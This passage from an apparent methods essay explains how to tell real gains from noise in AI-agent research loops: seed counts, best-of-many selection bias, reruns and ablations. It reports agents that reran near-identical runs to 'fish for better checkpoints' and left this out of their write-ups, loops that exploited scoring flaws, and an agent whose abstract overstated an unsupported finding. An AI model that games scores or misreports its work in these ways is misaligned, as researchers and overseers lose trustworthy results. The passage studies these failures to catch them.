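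| True gain (points) | Size in standard errors, one run each | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 19 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. d should be the smallest gain worth having, because the observed gain may be partly luck. If that is 0.7 points, the comparison needs 24 runs in total. Four already exist, so 20 more are needed, half the number of attempts the agent made (40). In a loop like Karpathy's, where a run takes five minutes, all 24 would take two hours.

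Few machine learning papers have met this standard. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends 29 training runs to detect an improvement of typical published size with a 5% chance of missing it. The paper defines such an improvement as one where the new method beats the old in 75% of paired runs, which is a gain slightly smaller than s if the noise is normally distributed.

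### Where the formula breaks down

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve and treats s as known. With only a few runs, s is uncertain, so the threshold has to rise from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per system and to 2.78 with three. Using 1.96 with three runs per system would produce a "significant" difference between identical systems about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The higher threshold also means that five runs per system would detect the 1.1-point gain only about 72% of the time, so six would be safer.

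Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test, which makes this correction and also allows the two versions to have different spreads. Their own example shows that relying on any single test can mislead. Two algorithms that perform equally well, run with five seeds each, differed at p = 0.031, below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Some scores don't follow a bell curve. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a program by trial and error. One of the tests requires a car to climb a hill. A run either succeeds and scores around −130, or fails and scores −200. One rewritten algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds but −144.9 over ten, because two of the three happened to fail. In such cases the number of successes is more informative than the mean. The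 rewritten algorithm succeeded with eight of ten seeds and the original with none.

On a robot pick-and-place task, the mean return rose 141-fold, from 6.8 to 964.7. The higher mean came from three seeds, which scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so two of the three did worse than the old mean. Li and colleagues describe this as a solution that "sometimes trains". Reporting only the mean would make it look much more dependable.

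### Gains that repetition put in doubt

Xu and colleagues found that a method's effect can change sign with the random seed. They tested a form of self-training in which a language model solves each problem several times and then trains on the solutions that reach its most common answer. With the same data and budget, accuracy on 175 maths problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. On a second set of problems, it changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. An agent that ran only the first seed would have reported a gain on both sets.

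A related method, which trains only on solutions with the correct answer, gained 5.6 to 6.9 points on those 175 problems across all seeds. The variation in gains between seeds can therefore differ greatly between two methods, even with the same model and test.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) estimates how often a single comparison would make a real improvement look like a loss. The same training update had produced scores from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds. With that much variation, a true gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time. The invented classifier's scores vary much less, but a true gain of 0.7 points would still look like a loss in about 20% of comparisons between two single runs.

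RLDiscover's results show that gains are harder to distinguish from random variation when the baseline is strong. When Li and colleagues started from their own basic version of one algorithm, the median gain was 39.8% over 17 tasks. When they started from stronger open-source versions on nine of those tasks, every score rose, but the median gain was only 2.6%. Six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined seed spread, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds before and after the changes. On a simulated walking task, for example, the score rose from 4,672 to 4,690, and the combined spread was 411.

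One combined spread is also a lenient standard. With three seeds for each version, a gain must be at least 1.6 combined spreads to pass a t-test, and only one of the nine, at 2.22, is that large. But if the rewritten algorithms were no better than the originals, the chance of all nine scores rising would be only 1 in 512. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for improvement, because Li and colleagues had chosen the winners for their scores on the same three seeds. The system probably found real improvements on some of these tasks, but three seeds are too few to tell which.

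In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding models under 78 conditions with three seeds each and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points. They divide a gain by the typical standard deviation and treat a ratio below 1 as noise, between 1 and 2 as borderline, and above 2 as probably real. The invented report's 0.7-point gain has a ratio of 1.2, which is borderline, so it would need more seeds.

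The rule is useful for a first look, but it does not account for the number of runs. A ratio of 2 equals 1.4 standard errors with one run per side, 2.4 with three and 4.5 with ten. Shen and colleagues' guidance on how many seeds to use is also inconsistent. They recommend about 15 for a one-point gain, but their printed formula gives six and the formula above gives 23 per side. Their evidence against relying on a single seed is more convincing. In an experiment on shortening long training examples, one cut-off did better with two seeds, but another did better by 2.2 points with the third.

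### Rerunning the winners on fresh seeds

An agent can run these checks itself before it reports a gain. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built such a procedure around an agent that designs small neural networks to steer spacecraft. In one problem, the spacecraft must dock without entering a forbidden zone, and a lower score is better.

The procedure first measures the noise by running a fixed baseline on ten seeds. The baseline's mean was 8.45, with a standard deviation of 1.55. The agent then searches quickly, running each idea once. After 23 experiments, its best network had scored 0.33. The procedure then reruns the top few candidates on ten seeds not used in the search and reports the average of those reruns instead of the original score.

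The reruns changed which network ranked best. The network that had scored 0.33 averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and Jain and Linares reported that one. On their other problem, meeting a target in open space, the network that did best in the reruns also differed from the one with the best single score. In both problems the gain over the baseline was too large for noise to be a plausible explanation, but the reruns corrected the choice of network and the headline figure.

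The procedure accepts a result only if the rerun mean beats the baseline mean by two standard deviations of a single run and every rerun meets the safety limits. The docking network's gain was 5.2 standard deviations, well above the first requirement. But that requirement sets a minimum size for the gain, so it would reject many small gains that are real. For the invented classifier, the minimum would be 1.2 points, and a true 0.7-point gain would pass only by luck, however many reruns were done. A team that hopes to accumulate small improvements should instead compare the gain with its standard error.

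The procedure also discards any rerun whose training error is more than twice that of the original run, to exclude runs that lacked computing resources. The same filter could remove runs that failed because the neural network itself is unreliable, which would make the average look better. A reader should ask how many reruns the agent discarded and why.

Jain and Linares ran their agent only once on each problem, so their reruns measure the reliability of the final network but not of the search that found it. Zhong and colleagues repeated the search, and four runs of the same agent on one astronomy benchmark produced gains of 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%. Repeating the search matters for a claim that the agent can improve a model, but rerunning a particular change is enough for a claim about that change.

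### When one run costs too much to repeat

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, they would need about 11 seeds per condition, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not do that many runs, so they stopped interpreting the single-run differences. They kept one claim about accuracy, a 6.9-point effect of a second training phase, because it rested on 15 separately trained models. They also turned to outcomes that varied less, such as the median length of the model's reasoning, which stayed between 132 and 152 words across the three seeds, compared with about 1,010 words before training.

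Researchers can save compute by repeating only the baseline. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that ran each baseline three times and each variant once, using the baseline's spread as the noise estimate for both. This assumes that the variant is about as noisy as the baseline, so the researchers also ran some variants three times to check. The assumption can fail badly, as in Jain and Linares's docking problem, where the baseline's standard deviation was 1.55 and the winning network's was 0.07.

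Even if the assumption holds, running the new version only once limits what the design can detect, because the standard error can't fall below s no matter how many times the baseline is run. For the invented classifier, the observed gap would have to reach about 1.2 points (1.96 × 0.6) to rule out luck, so a gain of 0.7 points would not be enough.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the spread between runs in one's own setup rather than taking a noise estimate from another paper, because the spread depends on the combination of model, tasks and evaluation method. It advises against crediting any difference smaller than the measured spread.

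Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. The two versions in each pair use the same seed, so they see the training examples in the same order, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores. If s_d is the standard deviation of those differences and d is the gain to detect, the number of pairs needed is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × s_d² / d². If pairing halves the variance of the difference, so that s_d is 0.6 points, detecting a 0.7-point gain would take about six pairs instead of 12 runs of each version, plus one or two more pairs because the sample is so small. Pairing helps only if the shared seed pushes both scores in the same direction, which a change to the network's structure may prevent. A small pilot can estimate s_d.

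An agent can also free up compute for repeat runs by using less of it on the search. RLDiscover gives each candidate a short run on one seed, promotes the better ones to a longer run on two seeds, and trains the final five in full on three seeds. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes 87 hours of chip time per search, compared with about 1,330 for training every candidate in full. The short runs may discard methods that learn slowly at first, which would make the agent miss some discoveries but wouldn't create false claims.

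Runs on smaller models can also provide some evidence that a gain is real. Shen and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of data and found that performance followed a smooth curve, with an average prediction error of 0.4 points. They treat a result far off such a curve as more likely to be noise than a breakthrough. A gain that appears at several small sizes is more credible than one from a single large run, although it may still shrink or vanish at full size.

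If the budget covers only one full-size run of each version, the agent can still report both scores, the number of runs and whatever spread it has measured. Shen and colleagues advise treating any gain with a ratio below 2 as preliminary. A team might reasonably adopt such a change if it uses few resources and is easy to reverse, but should not use it as the baseline for further claims until someone has repeated the result.

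## Correcting for the best result among many attempts

The agent in the invented report made 40 attempts and reported the one that scored highest. Every score is partly luck, so the highest usually comes from an attempt that was luckier than most. The comparisons in the previous section treated the gated model as the agent's only attempt, but luck alone can produce a much bigger lead for the best of 40 attempts than for a single one.

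### How useless changes produce a winner

Suppose none of the 40 changes affects the score, so each attempt is just another run of the plain classifier. With seed noise of 0.6 points, the 40 scores scatter around the plain classifier's true mean. About half are above it, and the highest is well above it.

For n independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average size of the largest draw is

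m(n) = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integral runs over every value x that the largest draw could take, weighting each by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. The table gives some values and the number of edits a loop would keep if it accepted every new high score.

| Useless attempts | Average best, in standard deviations | Average best with noise of 0.6 points | Edits the loop keeps, on average |
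|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

The best of 40 worthless attempts would therefore score about 1.3 points above the baseline's mean, more than the 1.1 points the agent claimed. A single worthless attempt would have a 3.3% chance of beating that mean by at least 1.1 points, but the chance that at least one of 40 does is 1 − 0.967⁴⁰, or 74%.

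The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts and in direct proportion to the noise. Cutting the search from 40 attempts to 20 would lower the average best result only from 1.3 points to 1.1, while halving the noise would lower it to 0.65.

The last column of the table comes from a model that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a null loop. No proposal in it is better than the starting system, and the loop accepts any proposal that outscores the current version. The starting system's score counts as the first draw. The second score is the higher of two with probability 1/2, the third is the highest of three with probability 1/3, and so on, so N proposals produce 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1) acceptances on average. The reported gain is never negative, and its average is the noise multiplied by m(N + 1), but the average gain in an independent test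 is zero. A search that finds no real improvement would therefore still log about three or four improvements in 40 attempts.

Chen and colleagues' model treats the errors as independent, but in real searches, versions scored on the same validation examples share some of their errors, which reduces the bias. If the errors were identical, the null loop would accept nothing. They therefore offer the model as a reference point, not an upper limit.

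### Fishing in InnovationEval

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task and what the agents did.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had introduced in January. When developers train a language model by trial and error on code or maths, the model usually learns only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses text that explains a failure, such as an error message, so the model learns from its mistakes.

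Epoch AI gave the task to two agents, one running Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had seen the paper. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and no internet access. It had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing baseline by coming up with ideas, coding them, analysing the results and trying again until it succeeded or gave up.

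Neither Fable 5 nor Sol came close to SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, both reran almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the bias in the results is the same in each case.

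Repeating a run is good practice if the agent reports the average, but the highest of ten reruns overstates a program's score by about 1.5 standard deviations. Readers who count only the distinct ideas an agent tried will miss this, because the reruns all test the same idea. If the agent picks the best checkpoint from each run, it has even more scores to choose from, although neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar scores.

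Fable 5's method turned out not to improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. The drop combines two corrections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reruns alone. Even the remaining 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Both write-ups gave detailed descriptions of new mechanisms that did little, and barely mentioned the existing work behind them.

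More models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its account, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as finding them.

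These results come from one task and a comparison with one human method, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise. An agent that does badly at inventing a training method might do well at choosing data or speeding up code. The comparison is also demanding, because a published success has been selected from many human projects, most of which nobody hears about. The 15% therefore doesn't compare Sol with a typical researcher. The evidence of fishing is firmer because it comes from the transcripts and doesn't depend on the human method, but two agents on one task can't show how common fishing is. Agents may fish less when real gains are easier to find.

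### Lucky versions inside the loop

An agent that builds on its best-scoring attempts can mislead itself as well as its readers. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in systems that leave a language model unchanged and repeatedly rewrite the prompts, written skills or software around it. It tested two such methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Both methods scored each candidate on a single attempt at each of 18 validation tasks.

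The loops' own scores showed the systems improving by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When Zeng and colleagues rescored every version on the same 18 tasks, with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. Each task is worth 5.6 points, so the apparent improvement amounted to one or two tasks that happened to succeed when the loops scored them.

Some of the proposals had value. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote 100 skills, and Zeng and colleagues tested each 16 times on ten new tasks. A randomly chosen skill led to success 49.2% of the time. Picking the best of the 100 for each task raised the estimated rate to 61.8%, but in simulations where all 100 skills were equally good, the same calculation gave 58.4%. About 9 points of the 12.6-point gain were therefore luck, and the other 3.4 reflected real differences between the skills.

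The loops could not find the better skills. On another pool of 100, choosing between two skills by one scored attempt picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of an attempt were no more accurate.

Zeng and colleagues reduced validation noise in SkillOpt-Lite by averaging 16 attempts per task for each candidate instead of relying on one. Across 16 runs, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version would sometimes score 80% by luck and become the version to beat. No later version could reach 80%, so the loop rejected better versions and stalled within four rounds.

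The best run's 72.7% was measured over 32 test attempts per task, so luck explains little of it, but the 3-point rise in the mean is a better guide to what a user would get. Averaging also made each selection step take 16 times as much compute. These experiments cover only systems that leave the model unchanged, and most of the evidence on selection comes from Terminal-Bench, where scores are especially noisy. The problem may be smaller for loops that train models or that score programs without randomness.

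In the AutoSOTA logs, which do cover changes to machine learning code, 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onward. In a null loop, the shares would be 42% and at most 14%. The logged shares are well above these, which suggests that many of the gains were real.

That reassurance depends on how a loop compares scores. If it reruns the current version before each comparison, a useless change appears better half the time, so a success rate of 43% is close to chance. The useless changes it keeps will also show an average gain of about 1.13 times the noise. Noise of 0.27% would therefore be enough to produce the average gain of 0.3% that the late changes showed. However, the 43% counts crashes and timeouts as failures, so the rate among changes that ran properly was higher.

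The changes also became harder to judge in advance. Ji and Ding showed language models pairs of proposed changes from the logs, without the results, and asked which would improve the score more. When a model gave the same answer whichever change came first, it was right 82.8% of the time at the start of a search, but only 56.9% after the loop had at least three successes. Giving the models a short list of similar past attempts and their outcomes raised this later accuracy to 83.5%. Screening proposals this way also avoids selection bias from lucky scores, because the model chooses before any proposal has been scored.

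### Winners that exploit a flawed score

A score that was high by luck will tend to fall when someone repeats the run, but a program that exploits a fault in the scoring will do well every time. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives an example from biology. Agents wrote programs to find motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The search scored these programs with a quick test on artificial data for 15 proteins, but the aim was to do well on data from 53 real proteins.

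To test whether repeated editing had caused agents to exploit the quick test, Smith collected programs from agents that each made a single attempt. One prompt produced 114 programs, and another produced 83 that Smith could score on the real data. Smith then simulated drawing programs at random from each set and choosing the one that did best on the quick test. With the first set, this selection exploited the test's flaw without repeated editing. Larger draws led to worse results on the real data because they more often included one program that scored highest on the quick test but failed on real proteins.

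With the second set, results improved with larger draws and then levelled off. The decline in the first set comes from a single bad program, so the experiment shows that such a decline can happen but not how often. Repeated editing can make the problem worse. In one of Smith's longer runs, the score on the quick test climbed above 1.0, while accuracy on the real data (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

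Zeng and colleagues found similar faults behind many of the largest gains they examined. Questions on one mathematics test often included the option that another answer is correct "but a stronger result can be proven". That option was right in all 85 questions where it appeared, and one of the methods had produced a skill with an instruction to prefer it. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the scoring of this and other tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some gains remained, including 5 to 8 points on a question-answering test, which came from better searching.

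### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

The simplest protection against changes that scored best by luck is to rerun them on fresh seeds and leave out their original scores, as Jain and Linares did. The table shows the apparent gain from trying 40 changes with no real effect under different reporting methods, assuming the baseline's mean is known precisely and each run has noise of 0.6 points.

| What the agent reports | Runs of the new versions | Average false gain (points) |
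|---|---|---|
| The best single run | 40 | 1.30 |
| The best average, with three seeds for every attempt | 120 | 0.75 |
| The best of five finalists, each averaged over ten fresh seeds | 90 | 0.22 |
| The winner alone, averaged over ten fresh seeds | 50 | 0 |

Ten extra runs to confirm a single finalist remove the bias, while 80 spread over the whole search remove less than half of it. A small bias returns if the agent confirms several finalists and reports the best, or if it resumes searching after a disappointing confirmation and reports only the successful one.

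Fresh seeds don't protect against quirks in the validation data, which will favour the same winner again. Testing on images that played no part in the search removes this advantage. But fresh seeds are still needed, because a lucky seed may produce a model that really is better than most. Such a model will do well on any images, and a team could sensibly use it, but the improvement comes from the seed rather than the gate, so training the gated design again with a different seed will produce an ordinary model.

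Neither remedy corrects a fault in the scoring program. Chen and colleagues use λ for how much of the search score's systematic error the final test shares. If the search has raised that error by b points, the final test overstates the true gain by λ × b on average. For example, if half a point of the gated model's gain comes from a scoring bug, testing on new images with the same scoring program gives λ = 1 and leaves the whole half point in place. A different scoring program helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

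Many studies skip these checks. Chen and colleagues examined published systems that their developers describe as self-improving. In a random sample coded by people, 45% of the studies tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, and 14% repeated the whole search at least twice and tested the results this way.

If new runs aren't feasible, a reader can correct for the number of attempts instead. The usual method divides the significance threshold by that number, so with 40 attempts, 5% becomes 0.125%. A single run then has to beat the baseline's mean by 1.9 points instead of 1.2. This controls false alarms, but a change that truly adds 0.7 points would pass only about 2% of the time. The method also doesn't correct the size of the gain, and a change that passes is probably a real improvement whose measured gain was inflated by luck.

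The reader can estimate the size from the spread of all 40 scores. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.67 points, a variance of 0.45. Seed noise accounts for 0.6², or 0.36, so real differences between the attempts account for the remaining 0.09, a fifth of the total. If both the real differences and the noise are normally distributed, about a fifth of the winner's lead over the average attempt is real, so a lead of 1.1 points shrinks to about 0.2. Forty scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the true share could easily be zero or twice as large.

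Assuming that scores follow a bell curve can also give a misleading estimate of the best one. In Smith's first set, scores on the quick test had a mean of 0.764 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the formula predicts that the best of 15 would average 0.89. Drawing repeatedly from the actual scores gave 0.85. Smith used 0.85 as the standard for agents that got 15 rounds of testing and revision, since a loop that picks its best result should be compared with the best of as many independent attempts. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat the second set's figure, which was almost the same.

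A more direct test is to run the search so that it cannot succeed, for example by shuffling the feedback the agent receives. Any gain is then false, and the real search has to produce a larger one. For the classifier, a simple version trains the plain model with 40 different seeds and takes the highest score. This reproduces the actual noise without assuming a bell curve, but it takes as much compute as the original search and still misses any fault that inflates only the new versions' scores.

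All corrections for the number of attempts need an accurate count, which a log of every run provides. The software that launches the runs should write the log, because an agent can leave out reruns, as Sol did. The log should include crashed runs, repeats with new seeds and the checkpoints the agent compared. Logging doesn't correct the result by itself, since a report can list all 40 attempts and still present the best one's score as the expected result.

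Limiting access to the test set prevents another round of selection. Each time an agent uses a test score to choose between versions, it adds another attempt to the search, and test scores did influence the choices of the systems that Luo and colleagues tested. A service can prevent this by holding the test data and scoring only one final version. Overfitting to the test set may be less severe than the theoretical worst case, as it was in studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions cited by Chen and colleagues, but those studies don't cover agents that can make hundreds of attempts overnight. Sealing the test set also doesn't correct the bias in validation scores, which the agent can still report as if they were unbiased.

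Rules for accepting changes can limit false improvements during the search. A loop can require a minimum lead or average several runs before it promotes a new version to replace the current one. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, REUSE, which also accounts for repeated use of the same data. In their experiments, the share of false promotions was as high as 20.7% under existing rules and zero under REUSE. However, strict rules also reject small improvements that are real.

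In the invented report, the three gated runs scored 72.12%, 71.58% and 71.40%. Suppose the first was the winning run of the search and the agent added the other two afterwards. Only those two were not selected for their scores, and they average 71.49%, which is 0.5 points above the single plain run. The standard error of that difference is 0.6 × √(1/2 + 1), or 0.73 points, so the data are about as consistent with a useless gate as with a useful one. The 12 gated runs that the previous section called for should all use new seeds, and the agent should commit to reporting their average before it starts them.

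## Finding which change produced the gain

Suppose the gain in the invented report has survived every check so far. The agent's final program beats the original, but it contains both the gate and the new schedule. To separate their effects, the reader trains the classifier with and without the gate under both the old and new schedules, using ten fresh seeds and the same tuning effort for each of the four combinations.

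| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Gate | 71.1% | 72.0% |

With seed noise of 0.6 points, the standard error of the difference between any two of these means is 0.6 × √(2/10), or 0.27 points. The final program beats the original by 1.0 points, or 3.7 standard errors, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The schedule alone adds 0.9 points, which is nearly all of the gain. The gate adds 0.1 points under either schedule, which is well within the noise.

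Averaging the gate's effect over the two schedules uses all 40 runs and cuts the standard error to 0.19 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.5. The gate may add a few tenths of a point, but not the 1.1 points that the agent claimed. That claim was unsupported before these runs, which provide good evidence that it is false.

Forty runs take as much computation as the agent's whole search. A reader who only wants to know whether to keep the gate can use 20 runs, ten of the final program and ten with the new schedule but no gate. Every run has to train the model from scratch, because forcing the gates shut in a trained model, as in the code check, shows whether the network relies on them but not how well a network trained without them would perform.

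### When adding and removing disagree

The four-way table contains two simpler kinds of ablation, one that adds a single change to the baseline and one that removes a single change from the final program. Their results matched for the gate, but they don't always match.

Let S₀ be the baseline's score, S_A and S_B the scores with only change A or only change B, and S_AB the score with both. The interaction is

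I = S_AB − S_A − S_B + S₀

I is the amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Adding A to the baseline raises the score by S_A − S₀, and removing A from the final program lowers it by S_AB − S_B. The second quantity minus the first is I. For the classifier, I = 72.0 − 71.1 − 71.9 + 71.0 = 0, so the two ablations agree. The table compares the classifier with two other invented cases.

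| Case | Baseline | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Gain from adding A | Loss from removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (A) and schedule (B) | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two cures for the same problem | 71.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two changes that need each other | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If two changes fix the same problem and together gain one point, removing them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Adding them one at a time to the original program will credit each with the full point. When two changes work only together, adding them one at a time makes both look useless.

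Interactions between edits also distort the logs of loops that accept one edit at a time, because each accepted edit changes the baseline for the next. If two edits fix the same problem, the log shows the whole gain for whichever the loop tries first and none for the other.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the noise of four means. Its standard error here is 0.6 × √(4/10), or 0.38 points, so the estimate of zero is compatible with a true interaction of up to about 0.7 points in either direction. The number of combinations also doubles with every change, so ten changes have 1,024 combinations, whereas adding them one at a time takes only 11 versions, including the baseline. A practical compromise is to test each change alone and then run combinations of those that seem to matter or that plausibly affect each other. Removing several changes at once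 saves runs, although the effects of a useful change and a harmful one in the same group can cancel out.

### Ablations of agents' edits

An agent's edits often differ greatly in value. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, had coding agents rewrite published programs that control robots. They then added individual edits to the original programs and scored the results on simulated episodes that the search had not used. For a navigation program called MapGPT, two of the search methods produced versions that succeeded 5.6 and 6.6 percentage points more often than the original. In each version, a single edit to how the program handles the robot's observations produced most or all of that gain by itself (5.7 and 5.2 points). Both edits made the program tolerate small errors in measured height. The other edits changed the success rate by between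 −3.6 and +0.3 points.

A report that called every edit in these versions an improvement would therefore have been mostly wrong. Even the 5.7-point edit made more than one change, because it also reworded the program's descriptions of direction. Each version was scored on three passes, so the small effects are too uncertain to rank.

The same method can find a harmful edit. A rewritten version of another navigation program, SmartWay, gained 4.0 points during the search but lost 9.0 on episodes not used in the search. Adding the edits separately showed that taking a vote among three of the model's answers lowered the score by 7.0 points, while checking whether the robot had arrived raised it by 1.0.

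*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for interactions between changes to an agent's harness, the program around a language model that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Two methods, AHE and HyperAgents, evolved eight harnesses from the starting harnesses MiniSWE and Codex. The model, GPT-5.4, stayed fixed. The researchers took two groups of changes, or components, from each evolved harness and added each group alone to the starting harness. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 97 banking-service tasks, with eight attempts per task.

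| Method and harness | Start | Component A only | Component B only | Complete system | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
| AHE, Codex | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| HyperAgents, Codex | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |

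In both HyperAgents cases, one component alone scored higher than the complete system, but only by 1.8 and 0.3 points. The complete MiniSWE system's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between passes. If the component's success rate varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two eight-pass means is about 2 points, so the component may not be better than the complete system.

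The evidence for the negative interactions is firmer, since both intervals exclude zero. In the MiniSWE case, the components added 7.0 and 4.6 points separately but only 5.2 together. Once the harness had component A, adding B brought no measurable benefit. Summing the separate gains would give 11.6 points, more than twice the actual combined gain.

This case also shows how hard it can be to test one component alone. Component A gave the model purpose-built tools for the banking system, and component B gave it a written service procedure that relied on those tools. To test the procedure without the tools, Wang and colleagues had to rewrite it for the original command line, so the version they tested differed slightly from the one in the complete system.

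On coding tasks, the complete system outscored each component alone in all four cases. In one case, the components alone scored 69.1% and 68.0%, below the starting score of 69.9%, but the complete system reached 72.6%, so the two may help only in combination. However, Wang and colleagues tested only selected parts of the evolved systems in the coding cases, so other changes may have contributed to the gain.

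### Placebo controls

Adding a component usually changes several things at once. A gate, for example, lets the network select signals, but it also adds parameters and computation. A placebo control keeps the added size or computation but removes the content that is supposed to matter. A suitable placebo for the gate is to train the same network but give each image the gate values computed for another image. The network has as many parameters and uses as much computation, but its gates can no longer respond to the image being processed.

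The schedule also needs a control, because it may have helped only by making the steps larger on average. The reader can test this by training with a constant step size equal to the new schedule's average. If that run also reaches 71.9%, the original steps were too small, and the gain should not be attributed to the schedule.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a case where placebo controls undid an agent's main claim. A coding agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol chose, carried out and wrote up five studies without human research advice. In the fifth, run 018, the agent tested whether satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising satellite data about a place, help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. It compared matching on ordinary terrain, surface water and drainage data with matching on the same data plus the embeddings.

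The agent had planned two kinds of control: runs with embeddings shuffled so that they no longer described the right places, and runs with other random seeds. Both changed the results by about as much as the real embeddings did. Before seeing any results, the agent had also written a rule for when to qualify its claim, but it did not follow the rule in the abstract of its first draft, where it presented the improvement as a finding.

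Every number in the draft was reproducible. A reviewing agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 regenerated the paper byte for byte. It also refitted the main model and six controls, and their predictions matched the stored ones exactly. It gave the draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability but marked the neglected controls as a critical fault, the only critical fault it found in the five studies. The research agent then changed its conclusion to say that an improvement attributable to the embeddings "was not established".

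The reviewer reran the agent's own code, so the exact match doesn't rule out a bug. One case also can't show how often agents overlook their controls. But the evidence against the claim was already in the agent's files. A reader can look for the same problem without training any models, by comparing the controls in the agent's plan with those in its abstract.

A placebo is only useful if it matches the change it stands in for. Wang and colleagues compared their components with short reminders to inspect the available tools or tests and check the work before finishing. Fifteen of the 16 components scored higher than the matching reminder, which suggests their specific content mattered. But the reminders were only a few sentences long, so they did not control for the length of the longer instructions. The reminders also lowered Codex's scores, from 30.3% to 28.6% on banking and from 69.9% to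 65.7% on coding, which made them easier to beat than the starting system. Only 11 of the 16 components scored higher than the starting system.

### Separating training from the harness

An agent that retrains a model and also rewrites its harness can easily credit one change with the other's gain. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research environment that can keep either the model or the harness fixed. An agent gets $500 of computing services per benchmark to improve a small target model. In a "Joint" run, it may change the training data, the training settings and the harness. In a "Data" run, it may change only the training data, and in a "Harness" run, only the harness.

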